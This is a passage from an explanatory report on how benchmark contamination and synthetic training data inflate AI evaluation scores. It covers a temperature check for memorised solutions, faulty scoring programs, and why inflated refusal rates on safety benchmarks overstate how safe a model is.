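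This can make useful synthetic data look harmful. Suppose a contaminated model scores 80% on a benchmark and 50% on a matched fresh test. Training it on good synthetic data dilutes what it memorised, so its benchmark score falls 6 points to 74%, while its fresh-test score rises 6 points to 56%. The Inflation Score is −12. The starting model therefore needs checking for leakage as much as the new one does.

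Schaeffer and colleagues found a simple check for memorised solutions. They raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model choose its words more randomly. This roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination and cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. At the higher temperature, a long solution gives a model many chances to stray from the memorised text. The researchers trained only on exact copies, so the check may not expose what a model learned from semantic duplicates, which may teach it several ways to write the same solution.

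They also found that a widely used scoring program marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong. With such a program, synthetic data could raise a score just by teaching the model to write answers in a form the program accepts. Scoring the reference solutions first would reveal the error.

### Problems nobody had solved

AI systems solved several open mathematical problems in 2026. Leaked answers can't explain these results, because nobody had solved the problems before.

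The models had probably learned many of their methods from published work, as human researchers do. Solving an open problem is still strong evidence of real mathematical ability, but it doesn't give the success rate that a benchmark estimates. It also doesn't show what synthetic data contributed, which would require a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the synthetic data.

### Capability tests and safety tests

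An inflated score on a capability test overstates what a model can do, so a customer may choose the wrong model or a developer may keep a poor training recipe. If the test measures a dangerous ability, such as finding ways to break into computers, the error at least leads to more caution than necessary. An inflated score on a safety test overstates how safe a model is, and may lead a developer to release it with too few precautions.

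A few points of inflation can matter more on a safety test because the failure rate is the important number. Suppose that synthetic examples of harmful requests raise a model's refusal rate from 90% to 99% on a public safety benchmark, but only from 90% to 93% on new requests of the same kind. The Inflation Score is 6 points, less than in the mathematics example, but the model complies with 7% of the new harmful requests, seven times the 1% measured on the benchmark.
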